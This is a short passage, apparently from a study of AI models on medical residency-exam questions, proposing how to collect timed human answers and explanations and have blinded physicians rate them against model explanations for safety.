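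Collecting human response times and explanations would require volunteers, ideally people about to take a residency exam who have not seen the questions. They could answer on a computer that records their times, then explain about 30 randomly chosen answers.

Physicians should then rate these alongside the models' explanations for the same questions, without knowing which came from people. The sample should include enough wrong answers from both people and models to show whether the physicians agree on which explanations are dangerous. In São Paulo, no explanation for a right answer seemed unsafe to all three raters.
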